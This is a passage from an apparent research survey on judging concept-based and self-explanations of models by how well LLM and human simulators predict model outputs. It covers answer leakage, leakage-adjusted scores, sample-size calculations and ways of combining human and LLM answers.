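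Jiang and colleagues instead train the simulator to ignore leaked answers. They use a small model to find the words in a rationale that reveal the answer, rewrite those words to fit each possible answer, and penalise the simulator for relying on them. On a set of yes/no questions, adding the answer to human-written facts raised the score only from 0.115 to 0.119. But this method requires training a simulator, while ConSim only prompts one. The small model would probably also flag "teeth" as a leak, although the classifier may really use that concept to recognise dentists.

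### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed an earlier remedy, which keeps the leaking explanations but limits their influence on the score. It evaluated rationales that accompany the test items themselves. For instance, one question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the rationale is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A simulator can pick the model's answer, "exhaustion", without reading the question.

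Attributions can leak in the same way as rationales. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an attribution method with access to the correct label can select features that predict the label better than the whole input does.

For each item i, let xᵢ be the input, eᵢ the explanation and ŷᵢ the model's output. The notation 1[ŷᵢ | …] is 1 if the simulator predicts ŷᵢ from the material after the bar, and 0 otherwise. The explanation's effect on that item is:

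dᵢ = 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ] − 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ]

An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone, so kᵢ = 1[ŷᵢ | eᵢ]. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) averages the effect within each group and then gives the two groups equal weight:

LAS₀ = average of dᵢ over the items with kᵢ = 0

LAS₁ = average of dᵢ over the items with kᵢ = 1

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

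Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points on average, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary average gain is 26 points, but LAS is only 10. In one experiment, a simulator correctly predicted 93.7% of a model's outputs using its explanations, yet LAS was −15.8 points because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the simulator.

Hase and colleagues don't consider leaking explanations bad in themselves. By their estimate, 85% of human explanations leak on one dataset and 97% on another. To check the measure, three of the researchers acted as simulators on 600 items. Their judgements of leakage correlated at 0.53 with the automated ones, but the correlation for the explanations' effects on individual items was only 0.29. LAS also varied with the simulator. Human explanations scored 4.3 with one language model and −1.1 with another, although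 the margins of error were 2 to 3 points.

LAS does not transfer well to ConSim, where all the test texts share one global explanation. If we remove the text, the simulator has nothing to distinguish one item from another. If it always answers "Class_0", then kᵢ = 1 for the items where the model also answered "Class_0". The formula would then sort the items by the model's predicted class instead of by leakage.

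We could instead count a class as leaking if the simulator can work out its real name from the explanation. With classes-as-concepts, every class would leak, so the group without leaks would be empty and LAS would be undefined. Jiang and colleagues had the same problem with rationales that all state the answer. Even when both groups contain items, LAS₁ includes the simulator's gain from the leak. In Jiang and colleagues' test on yes/no questions, rationales that only restated the question and answer had a LAS of 0.131, while human-written facts had 0.024.

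### Giving the baseline the same information

A better approach is to put the leaked information in the baseline. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each rationale r with a sentence b that merely combines the question and the answer y. Their score is:

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here g and g′ are the probabilities that two trained models give to the answer, one with the rationale and one without it. A rationale that only repeats b should score about zero. Similarly, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the predictor always sees the model's original answer, so revealing that answer doesn't raise an explanation's score.

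For ConSim, the equivalent of b is the list that matches each anonymous label to its real name. If the baseline and explanation prompts both include this list, a method can no longer gain by revealing the classes. But this makes the names visible again, and when names were visible, concepts improved the score by only one to three points with most simulators. Hiding the names doesn't avoid the task-solving shortcut, because a simulator that works out the names can still use it.

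Poché and colleagues recommend including classes-as-concepts or a similar baseline in every anonymised test. The baseline is easy to add and would show when a ranking could be due to leakage. But it can't show how informative a lower-scoring method is about the model, since that method may combine useful information with a less obvious clue to the class names.

### Errors, invented tasks and planted quirks

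Scoring the model's errors separately would remove much of the benefit of decoding. Suppose a simulator that knows the names of three classes matches 90% of the classifier's correct outputs and 40% of its errors, for an overall score of 0.65. Guessing would match 33% of each, so knowing the names adds 57 points on the correct outputs but only 7 on the errors. Researchers could calculate these separate scores from predictions they already have.

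The test should still include correct outputs. If every item were an error and there were only two classes, a simulator that detected this could score almost perfectly by reversing its own answers. Scoring errors separately doesn't remove all leakage, because a simulator given the class names will make some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

Another option is an invented task, such as sorting biographies by an arbitrary rule. Prior knowledge would not help the simulator, and there would be no familiar class names to reveal. However, an explanation could still score well by describing the rule behind the gold labels, even if the classifier had learned only part of it. The simulator's predictions on the classifier's errors would therefore need a separate score here too.

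Planting a quirk in a classifier, such as the Delhi rule suggested earlier as a positive control, would test more directly whether an explanation describes a particular model. Researchers could train two biography classifiers that differ only in whether they follow this rule. They would then test the simulator, with class names visible, on texts where the classifiers disagree. An extraction method would get credit only if the simulator predicted the altered classifier better with that classifier's explanation than with the other's. Classes-as-concepts would get no credit, because its explanation is identical for both. But a method that finds an obvious planted rule may still miss the subtler causes of a classifier's ordinary errors, so this test would work best alongside a separate score for those errors.

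## People and LLM simulators tested on the same explanations

Nobody appears to have given people and LLM simulators the same concept-based explanations and compared their predictions. The closest evidence comes from explanations that language models write about their own answers. These explanations are short, and volunteers can read them without first learning about concepts or importance signs.

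### Agreeing on what an explanation implies

In 2023, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* set the pattern for these studies. A language model answers a question and explains its answer, and an LLM writes related questions. If the model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. For each related question, three Mechanical Turk workers judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. When there was an implied answer, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave it about 80% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

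Nobody answered the related questions without an explanation, so this figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped. The test could at least detect bad explanations, since the match fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to news summaries and medical advice. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into elements, such as "the key event". Annotators checked whether each element appeared in a new article and in the model's summary of it. They found 81% to 89% of the expected elements in the summaries, but only 51% to 59% in the medical advice.

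Both teams also gave the annotators' task to LLMs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The news and medical figures below are averages over three annotators.

| Task | Two people | A person and an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 0.50 | 0.49 (GPT-4), 0.34 (GPT-3) |
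| Choosing the better of two replies | 0.27 | 0.30 (GPT-4), 0.06 (GPT-3) |
| News summaries | 0.54 | 0.61 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Medical advice | 0.74 | 0.65 (GPT-4 Turbo) |

On three of the four tasks, a GPT-4 model agreed with a person about as well as another person did. For the two replies, this level of agreement was easy to match because people hardly agreed with each other.

These tasks are narrower than ConSim's. The annotators judged what an explanation implied or whether a text contained something, and the instructions limited how much they could rely on their own knowledge. ConSim's simulators can predict the explained model's outputs by any means, including solving the task themselves. An LLM could therefore read explanations much as people do and still make different predictions from theirs in ConSim.

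### Twenty-eight people and two LLM judges

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published in January 2026, collected actual predictions. Hong and Roth used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require some background knowledge. One question is whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up is whether they could if they were modified to have the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

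Hong and Roth made seven kinds of follow-up question. Three LLMs each wrote one kind. For the other four, they changed an assumption in the question (as with the modified Oscars), replaced a key word, changed a quantity word such as "all" to "some", or added background facts.

The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used LLMs often. They saw GPT-4's answer to the original question and predicted what it would answer to the follow-up, even if they thought that answer would be wrong, as the instructions required. They then made the same predictions again with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The table shows how often their predictions were right, and how often the weaker of two LLM judges gave the same answer as they did.

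| Follow-up question | People right, without → with explanation | Judge agrees with people, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.56 |
| Changed assumption | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.35 → 0.30 |
| Added facts | 0.76 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.82 |
| Replaced word | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.74 → 0.74 |
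| Changed quantity | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.74 → 0.74 |
| Overall | 0.614 → 0.634 | 0.601 → 0.591 |

The overall gain of 0.02 is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If the two rounds were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.614 × 0.386/700 + 0.634 × 0.366/700) ≈ 0.026

The 95% interval would then run from about −0.03 to 0.07. But people answered the same questions twice, so a better test would compare how many predictions switched to right with how many switched to wrong. A net gain of 14 is significant if only 50 switched, for example 32 to right and 18 to wrong (p ≈ 0.05). If 100 switched, p rises to about 0.16. We can't tell from the averages how many switched, and people may have improved just from seeing the same question again. The study is therefore weak evidence that the explanations improved people's predictions.

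The explanations had a much larger effect on confidence, raising the average from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Hong and Roth found that a persuasive detail could mislead participants. In their example, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. A survey of how well people felt they understood GPT-4 would have made these explanations look clearly successful.

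### What 60% agreement means

If people and the judge each said "yes" half the time, they would agree on half of the yes/no questions by chance. Agreement of 0.601 would then be a kappa of (0.601 − 0.5)/0.5 ≈ 0.20, and 0.591 would be about 0.18. If both said "yes" 60% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.52 and the kappa for 0.601 would fall to 0.17. The stronger judge did worse, averaging 0.566 agreement in both rounds, a kappa of about 0.13. In the 2023 study, which also used StrategyQA, GPT-4 reached a kappa of 0.49 on the easier task of saying what an explanation implied.

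Even the 0.20 may not reflect any similarity in how people and the judge made their predictions. In the table, the judge's agreement with people closely follows people's accuracy. A judge that was always right would agree with people exactly as often as they were right. One that was usually right would produce a similar pattern, even if it had nothing else in common with them. If people are right with probability h, the judge with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability:

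ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

For h = 0.61 and a = 0.8, this is about 0.57. With around 350 shared questions per round, the observed 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so it is compatible with unrelated mistakes. Agreement also didn't rise when both received the explanations, though we might expect it to if both used them in the same way.

The stronger judge's low agreement with people is hard to reconcile with its accuracy. With explanations, it agreed with people on only 48% of the questions with added facts. People were right on 82% of these questions, and the judge was right about as often on a larger set of the same kind. Two predictors that are each right on 82% of a set of questions must agree on at least 64% of them. The judge may have done unusually badly on the 50 shared questions, or some answers may have been counted differently when agreement was calculated.

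### Answering more often or predicting better

The two LLM judges seemed to gain far more from the explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 0.30 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker judge, and by about 0.15 for GPT-4.1, the stronger one. But these averages cover explanations from three models and many more questions, while people saw 50 of GPT-4's answers. The judges could also decline to guess, which counted as wrong, whereas people had to choose "yes" or "no".

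The detailed results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, averaged here over the seven kinds of question, show the effect of declining. The last column replaces each refusal with a coin toss.

| Judge | Explanation | Answered | Right when it answered | Right overall | Right with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 52% | 84% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 85% | 87% | 74% | 81% |
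| GPT-4.1 | No | 64% | 84% | 54% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 81% | 86% | 70% | 79% |

The explanations mainly led the judges to answer more often. Their accuracy on the questions they answered rose by only 2 or 3 points. If each refusal is replaced with a coin toss, the overall gains shrink from 30 to 13 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 16 to 7 for GPT-4.1. If the judges would have been as accurate on the questions they refused as on those they answered, the gains are only about 2 points each, the same as people's.

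We can't tell where in this range a forced choice would put them, but much of the apparent gap between people and LLMs may come from the answer options. The detailed results also contain mistakes. In 4 of the 84 rows, the share of correct predictions exceeds the share of questions answered, which is impossible. None of those rows is in the table above.

ConSim asks for a class for every text, so refusals don't inflate its gains in this way.

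### Weaker simulators gain more, but people may not

GPT-4.1 gained half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Hong and Roth attribute to GPT-4.1 having less room to improve. The table suggests it had less room because it already answered more questions without explanations, though both judges were right 84% of the time when they did answer. On questions with added facts, GPT-4.1 answered 96% without an explanation and gained only 0.01, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 67% and gained 0.22.

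Stronger simulators can also gain less from explanations when refusals aren't the cause, as Mayne and colleagues found with the predictors they tested. A modest gain can therefore mean either that the explanation was poor or that the simulator didn't need it.

Without explanations, people were 61% accurate, compared with 68% and 72% for the judges with coin tosses. Explanations raised people's accuracy by only 2 points, which suggests that the weakest predictors don't always gain the most. The comparison is rough because the judges' figures cover more questions, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. A person may predict badly because they lack information that the explanation supplies, or because they can't work out what the explanation implies for a new question. More information helps only with the first problem. An LLM whose unaided accuracy matches people's is therefore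 not necessarily a good substitute for them.

### Normalised simulatability gain

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is Mayne and colleagues' name for the measure introduced earlier, the share of the possible improvement that an explanation achieves. For the 28 people, NSG is 0.02/0.386, or about 5%.

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models. NSG rose steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family, from 11% to 36%, but showed no such trend among the proprietary models. NSG also varied by task, averaging 43% for diabetes predictions and 6% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from every Gemma 3 model made the predictions worse, with an NSG of −30% for the 12-billion-parameter version.

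The five LLM predictors ranked the 18 models fairly consistently. Their Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.75. It rose to 0.95 between groups of four predictors, but any two such groups share three members, so they were bound to agree closely. As with ConSim's simulators, these figures measure agreement only among LLMs.

The ranking also depends on the baseline. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest NSG of all 18 models in the main test, where the baseline included the model's answer to the original question. When Mayne and colleagues compared only the Qwen models, using a baseline without that answer, the same model had the highest NSG of the group. It gave nearly the same answer to every case, so seeing one answer made the others easy to predict. In ConSim, the NE1 baseline has no learning examples and NE2 has 20, so methods could also rank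 differently depending on which baseline is used to measure their gains.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. The paper trains a language model so that its stated rules for refusing requests match its behaviour. The training can change the rules, the behaviour or both. Another LLM then predicts whether the model will refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the stated rules. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

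| Training | Accuracy without the rules | NSG | Accuracy with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | −0.09 | about 71% |
| Change the rules | 73.2% | 0.81 | about 95% |
| Change the behaviour | 78.5% | −0.29 | about 72% |

Changing the behaviour made the model slightly easier to predict with the rules but much easier to predict without them, so NSG fell. Pres and colleagues point out that NSG was designed to compare explanations of a fixed behaviour. They also suspect that the original rules were too vague and that the new behaviour didn't fully generalise. The gain without normalisation also fell, from about −2 points to −6, so the problem isn't specific to normalisation.

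This objection matters when researchers compare gains between models. For example, the change that lets NMF run on DistilBERT may also make DistilBERT's outputs easier or harder to predict. The objection doesn't affect a comparison of extraction methods on one explained model, because the methods all share a baseline.

### Attributions against rationales

Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) compares forms of explanation using only LLM judges. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. An attribution method found the parts of the passage that most influenced the original answer, and a fixed template put them into words. The table gives the average gain in predictions that exactly matched the small model's answer.

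| Explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 21.5 points |
| Most important sentence | 13.8 points |
| Most important sentence and words | 8.6 points |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.5 points |
| Selected evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 2.1 points |
| Most important word | −0.3 points |

When DeepSeek-R1 repeated the test for one of the models, it also gained most from step-by-step reasoning, and the sentence was again the best form of attribution. But the ranking of explanation types is less stable across tasks. In the January study, justifications written after the answer did as well as step-by-step reasoning, while here they are 18 points behind. Hong and Roth trained student models on the explanations, as Pruthi and colleagues had done. The results agreed with the judge's for step-by-step reasoning, but the correlation was weak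 or negative for the template attributions.

Part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning may come from leakage. One follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning shown to the judge begins with the statement that the passage doesn't mention that office. This nearly gives away the model's answer, which was that the passage doesn't say. If many explanations address the follow-up question this directly, the test is much easier than it looks.

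Much of the reasoning also applied to other models. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that most of the benefit remained when they used another model's explanation. A self-explanation may therefore produce a large gain more because it explains the task well than because it explains the model well.

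### From self-explanations to concepts

In both settings, LLM readers seem to lose information when explanations are reworded. GPT-4o mini's fluent version of the attributions helped the judge little, and in the 2026 replication of ConSim, labels written by an LLM did worse than plain word lists. Neither study tested people, who might find fluent versions easier to use, so a ranking of description methods is one of the less safe results to generalize from LLMs to people.

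The poor result for single words is less relevant to concepts. A highlighted word comes from one passage, so the judge can't tell from it what to expect for another question. ConSim's word lists describe a pattern across many texts, and the signs connect that pattern to a class.

The agreement figures need recalculating for ConSim's tasks. With ten equally common professions, chance agreement is 0.10 instead of 0.50, so 60% agreement would give a kappa of (0.60 − 0.10)/0.90 ≈ 0.56. But people and an LLM would both label most dentists' biographies "dentist", so they could often agree on ordinary biographies even if they used the explanations quite differently. Agreement on the explained model's errors would be more informative.

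Concept-based explanations also take more work to use, because the reader has to combine many word lists and annotated examples and apply them to unrelated texts. An LLM has the whole prompt available for every prediction, while a person has to search it or rely on memory. People and LLMs could therefore differ more on concepts than they did on self-explanations, and more on long lists of concepts than on short ones.

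## Checking LLM simulators against a small human sample

Nobody appears to have compared how people and LLMs rank concept-based explanation methods. But behavioural scientists have made many similar comparisons, because they would also like to replace human participants with LLMs.

### LLMs as research participants

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs' moral ratings respond to small changes in wording that greatly change the meaning. They reworded 30 short moral scenarios. For example, a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted" prisoners became one to release "rightfully convicted" prisoners. Each of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), while four LLMs rated both versions.

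| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments, did no better than the original Llama. On the prisoner scenario, people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 3.86 to 3.81.

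GPT-4o mini is also ConSim's main simulator. In ConSim's explanations, changing just two characters, from "++" to "−−", reverses the stated relationship between a concept and a class. Researchers could reverse all the signs and see whether the simulator's predictions change. The moral scenarios were deliberately difficult, though, and newer models may handle them better.

The best evidence for LLM participants comes from predicting the results of whole experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the responses in each condition of 70 preregistered US survey experiments, which had more than 100,000 participants in total. They then calculated the effects from the simulated responses. These predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, so they were at least as accurate as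 human forecasters' predictions.

Two studies from November 2026 are also encouraging. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used simulated participants to repeat three experiments on foreign-policy decisions. The LLM results led to the same conclusions as the human results when participants decided alone. When they decided in groups, the effects pointed the same way in five of six comparisons, although chance alone would produce at least that many matches 11% of the time. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, an LLM trained on human behaviour, and reports 82% to 94% lower error in the estimated size of experimental effects.

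However, LLMs tend to find effects where people show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 156 psychology and management studies. LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. This kind of error matters when comparing explanation methods, because several human studies found no difference between them.

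Realistic answers don't guarantee accurate estimates of treatment effects either. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared three LLMs with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The similarity between simulated and human answers was only weakly related to how accurately the simulations predicted treatment effects. Choosing the most realistic model or prompt sometimes made these predictions less accurate.

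### Piloting, screening and replacing

How closely an LLM must agree with people depends on what researchers use it for. Piloting, which means looking for flaws in a study before people take it, requires the least agreement. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, have 50 simulated participants answer a draft questionnaire and examine their written reasoning for different interpretations of the same question. One draft asked how often people had encountered AI-made content. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognise it, so the question conflated exposure with the ability to detect it.

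The simulated participants don't have to answer as people would, because a question with several plausible readings needs rewriting whether a person or an LLM finds them. In a simulatability study, a pilot might reveal that some readers think a minus sign means a concept is absent from the text, when it means the concept counts against a class. Twelve researchers who tried the tool on their own studies found it useful. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns a published study into a program that LLM participants can run, so researchers can try out the procedure and the analysis. Both teams present their tools as preparation for a human study.

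Screening, or choosing which methods deserve a human study, requires more, because the LLM's ranking has to be roughly right, at least about which methods are promising. Zhu and colleagues recommend using LLMs for screening. Hullman and colleagues agree that this is less risky than replacing people, but warn that LLM rankings are coarser than they look. In one set of experiments they describe, an LLM correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both mistakes were on smaller effects.

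If researchers use an LLM to screen explanation methods and test only the highest-ranked ones on people, they will discover if one of those methods doesn't help, but not if a rejected method would have. Including at least one low-ranked method in the human study would help detect the second kind of mistake.

Replacing the human study is the most demanding use of an LLM simulator, because no later step corrects the LLM's errors. Hullman and colleagues explain that a small average error isn't enough to justify the replacement, because it also matters whether the errors differ between the methods being compared. Kenny and colleagues' condition for preserving a ranking depends on the same thing. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

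Good results on published experiments don't show that an LLM can replace human participants in a new study, since it may have read about those experiments in training. To show that the LLM's errors wouldn't change the result of a new comparison, researchers would need the human answers they wanted to avoid collecting.

### How many human answers a difference requires

Suppose people's accuracy is near 0.66 and we want an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two methods at the usual 5% threshold. If all judgements are independent, the number needed for each method is about:

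n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.66 × 0.34 / d²

The first bracket combines the 5% threshold with the 80% chance of detection. The table shows the formula's results for differences like those in the 2026 replication of ConSim, assuming each person predicts 20 outputs.

| Difference | Where LLM simulators showed it | Judgements per method | People per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Revealing hidden class names, against no explanation | 180 | 9 |
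| 0.03 | One of the larger average gains from concepts with visible names | 3,900 | 195 |
| 0.015 | SAE against other concept methods with visible names | 15,600 | 780 |
| 0.004 | LIME's largest average lead over another attribution method | 220,000 | 11,000 |

The one effect that a small study could easily confirm is the benefit of revealing class names, which says nothing about the explained model.

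The real numbers would be higher because answers from the same person aren't independent. If their correlation is 0.05, for instance, collecting 20 answers per person multiplies the required sample by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, raising it from 780 people to about 1,500. Ranking six methods also involves 15 pairwise comparisons, and correcting the 5% threshold for all of them would nearly double the sample again.

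LLMs can detect such small differences because the same simulator can predict the same text with each explanation without remembering its previous answer, whereas a person can't forget one explanation before reading the next. If the simulator is right with only one of two methods' explanations on 15% of the texts, about 5,200 texts are enough to detect a difference of 0.015.

Many differences between methods in LLM rankings are therefore too small to confirm with people at a reasonable cost. They also have little practical importance, since a gain of 0.015 is one extra correct prediction in about 67 texts. It makes more sense to group methods with similar scores and test whether people do better with the top group than with the bottom one.

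### Combining human and LLM answers

Researchers might hope to reduce these numbers by adding LLM answers to a small human sample. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does this without assuming that the LLM is accurate. To estimate how well people predict a model with a given explanation, it starts with the human score and adjusts it:

estimate = Ȳ − λ(F̄ₙ − F̄ₙₑᵥᵥ)

Ȳ is the share of texts that people predict correctly, F̄ₙ is the LLM's score on those same texts, and F̄ₙₑᵥᵥ is its score on a much larger set of new texts. The number λ sets how much the LLM's answers count, so with λ = 0 the estimate uses only human answers.

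For example, suppose people correctly predict 124 of 200 outputs, a score of 0.62. The LLM scores 0.70 on the same texts and 0.66 on 10,000 others, so the 200 texts were probably easier than average. With λ = 0.5, the estimate of human accuracy becomes 0.62 − 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.66) = 0.60.

The LLM can score higher than people without affecting the estimate, because the subtraction removes any constant difference. The gain in precision depends on how strongly the LLM's correctness on each text correlates with people's. If this correlation is r and there are many LLM answers, the best choice of λ multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − r². With r = 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 0.034 to 0.030, as if people had made about 265 judgements instead of 200.

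PPI assumes that the LLM wasn't trained on the human answers in the study, and that the texts shown to humans come from the same population as the additional texts shown only to the LLM. If the model being explained is wrong on half of the texts in the human test, it must also be wrong on half of the additional texts.

The mixed-subjects design applies the same idea to experiments. To compare two explanation methods, it adjusts the difference between their human scores:

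estimated difference = D − λ(Lₙ − Lₙₑᵥᵥ)

D is the difference people show, and the two L terms are the differences the LLM shows on the human texts and on the new ones. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) presents software that also divides a budget between people and LLM predictions. In its example, a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. With $5,000, the software recommends spending 97% of the budget on 970 people and adding LLM predictions for 7,500 more cases. This is about as precise as using 1,900 people alone.

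That example is optimistic because it uses invented predictions whose correlation with the human answers is between about 0.64 and 0.77. Real gains have been smaller. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025), which introduced the design, used human and LLM decisions about moral dilemmas. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 LLM decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 more human decisions, which is about the gain we would expect from a correlation of 0.35. The same correlation would reduce the 15,600 judgements in the power calculation to only about 13,700.

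A simulator that ignores explanations would save even less. Its predictions might still help estimate a single method's score by showing which texts are easy. But if people judge both methods on the same texts, easy texts raise both scores and have little effect on the difference. The simulator scores both methods almost the same on every text, so both L terms are near zero and the adjustment has almost no effect.

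### When the LLM data make things worse

In practice, researchers have to estimate λ from the human sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that PPI++, the version that does this, is guaranteed to improve on using human data alone only when the sample is large. Its inventors had written that it always does. With few human answers, the estimate of λ is so noisy that it can add more error than the LLM removes.

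For data with a normal distribution, the correlation between human and LLM answers must exceed:

1/√(n − 2)

Cross-fitting is a safer procedure that estimates λ on one half of the human data and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves. It needs a correlation above 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of human answers. This threshold is about 0.28 with 30 human answers and 0.10 with 200. These values are only a rough guide because right-or-wrong answers aren't normally distributed.

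Using the whole sample to estimate both λ and the score lowers the threshold, but it can make the usual confidence intervals too narrow. Mani and colleagues prove that a standard way of calculating the variance always makes the combined estimate look more precise than the human estimate, even when it is less precise.

The closest available data, from Hong and Roth's study of self-explanations, are not promising. If the weaker LLM judge was right on 80% of the questions, its agreement with people implies a correlation of only about 0.08 between human and LLM correctness. Even with the best choice of λ, 200 human answers plus the LLM answers would then be about as informative as 201 human answers alone. The practical solution is to measure the correlation in a pilot and leave out the LLM answers if it is this low.

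PPI also doesn't validate the LLM for future use. Researchers still have to test a new extraction method with human participants, because the LLM may make different errors on that method's explanations.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) addresses the different question of whether an LLM can take over a labelling task from people altogether. The test needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the LLM agree with the rest. For example, if the person left out labels an item "physician" while the LLM and the two others label it "dentist", the LLM wins that item.

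The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the LLM match the others. Let a be the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the person, and b the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM, so that ties count towards both. The LLM beats that person if a is significantly greater than b − ε, where ε is an allowance for the LLM's lower cost. It passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for multiple tests. At least one LLM passed on nine of ten labelled datasets.

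The result depends on ε, which researchers have to choose. Suppose a is 0.80 and b is 0.85 for each of three people who label 100 items. The LLM is slightly worse than each person, but it passes comfortably with ε = 0.2 and fails with ε = 0.1.

The test also uses the group's shared answer as the best available substitute for the correct one. This makes sense for labelling, but a simulator should reproduce how people use an explanation, including where they misunderstand it. An LLM that ignored the explanations could still pass by agreeing with the majority on easy texts. To make the test useful for simulatability, researchers could apply it only to texts the explained model gets wrong and check that the LLM's answers change when people's do.

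### A protocol for comparing explanation methods

Poché and colleagues end their replication of ConSim with recommendations for tests that use only LLMs. The table adds steps based on the statistics of comparing LLMs with people.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Choose a new or difficult task that the simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge | Poché and colleagues |
| Include more of the explained model's errors than a random sample would | Poché and colleagues |
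| Add a baseline that only reveals the labels | Poché and colleagues |
| Use several simulators, prefer better ones, and report each one's results | Poché and colleagues |
| Test enough sets of texts, and report effect sizes as well as significance | Poché and colleagues |
| Give the same simulator the same material without explanations | Statistics |
| Decide in advance how small a difference is worth detecting | Statistics |
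| Give people a random subset of the texts, with the same explanations and baselines | Statistics |
| Include a method that the LLMs ranked low | Statistics |

Poché and colleagues use a no-explanation baseline throughout their experiments but don't list it among their recommendations. They don't recommend a human sample.

Some steps need adjusting when people take part. On an invented task, the label baseline should also include the rule that defines each class. Researchers should report results separately for the explained model's correct outputs and its errors, so that readers can estimate the score on ordinary texts. If the model is right on 90% of ordinary texts, the expected score is 0.9 times the score on correct outputs plus 0.1 times the score on errors.

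Using the best LLM makes sense for testing whether an explanation contains useful information, but that LLM isn't necessarily the most similar to people. Researchers can choose the simulator that agrees best with part of the human data, but they then have to measure its agreement on the rest. Measuring it on the same data they used to choose the simulator would make the agreement look better than it is.

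A first study could have four conditions: no explanation, the label baseline, the method the LLMs ranked highest and one they ranked low. If the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.07, each condition needs about 720 independent judgements. Assuming a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person, that means 70 people per condition, each making 20 judgements. The whole study would need 280 people and cost about $1,700 at the $6 per person assumed earlier. If it found no difference between two conditions, the margin of error would be about 0.05, so it could rule out larger effects but not the small gains usually found with LLM simulators.

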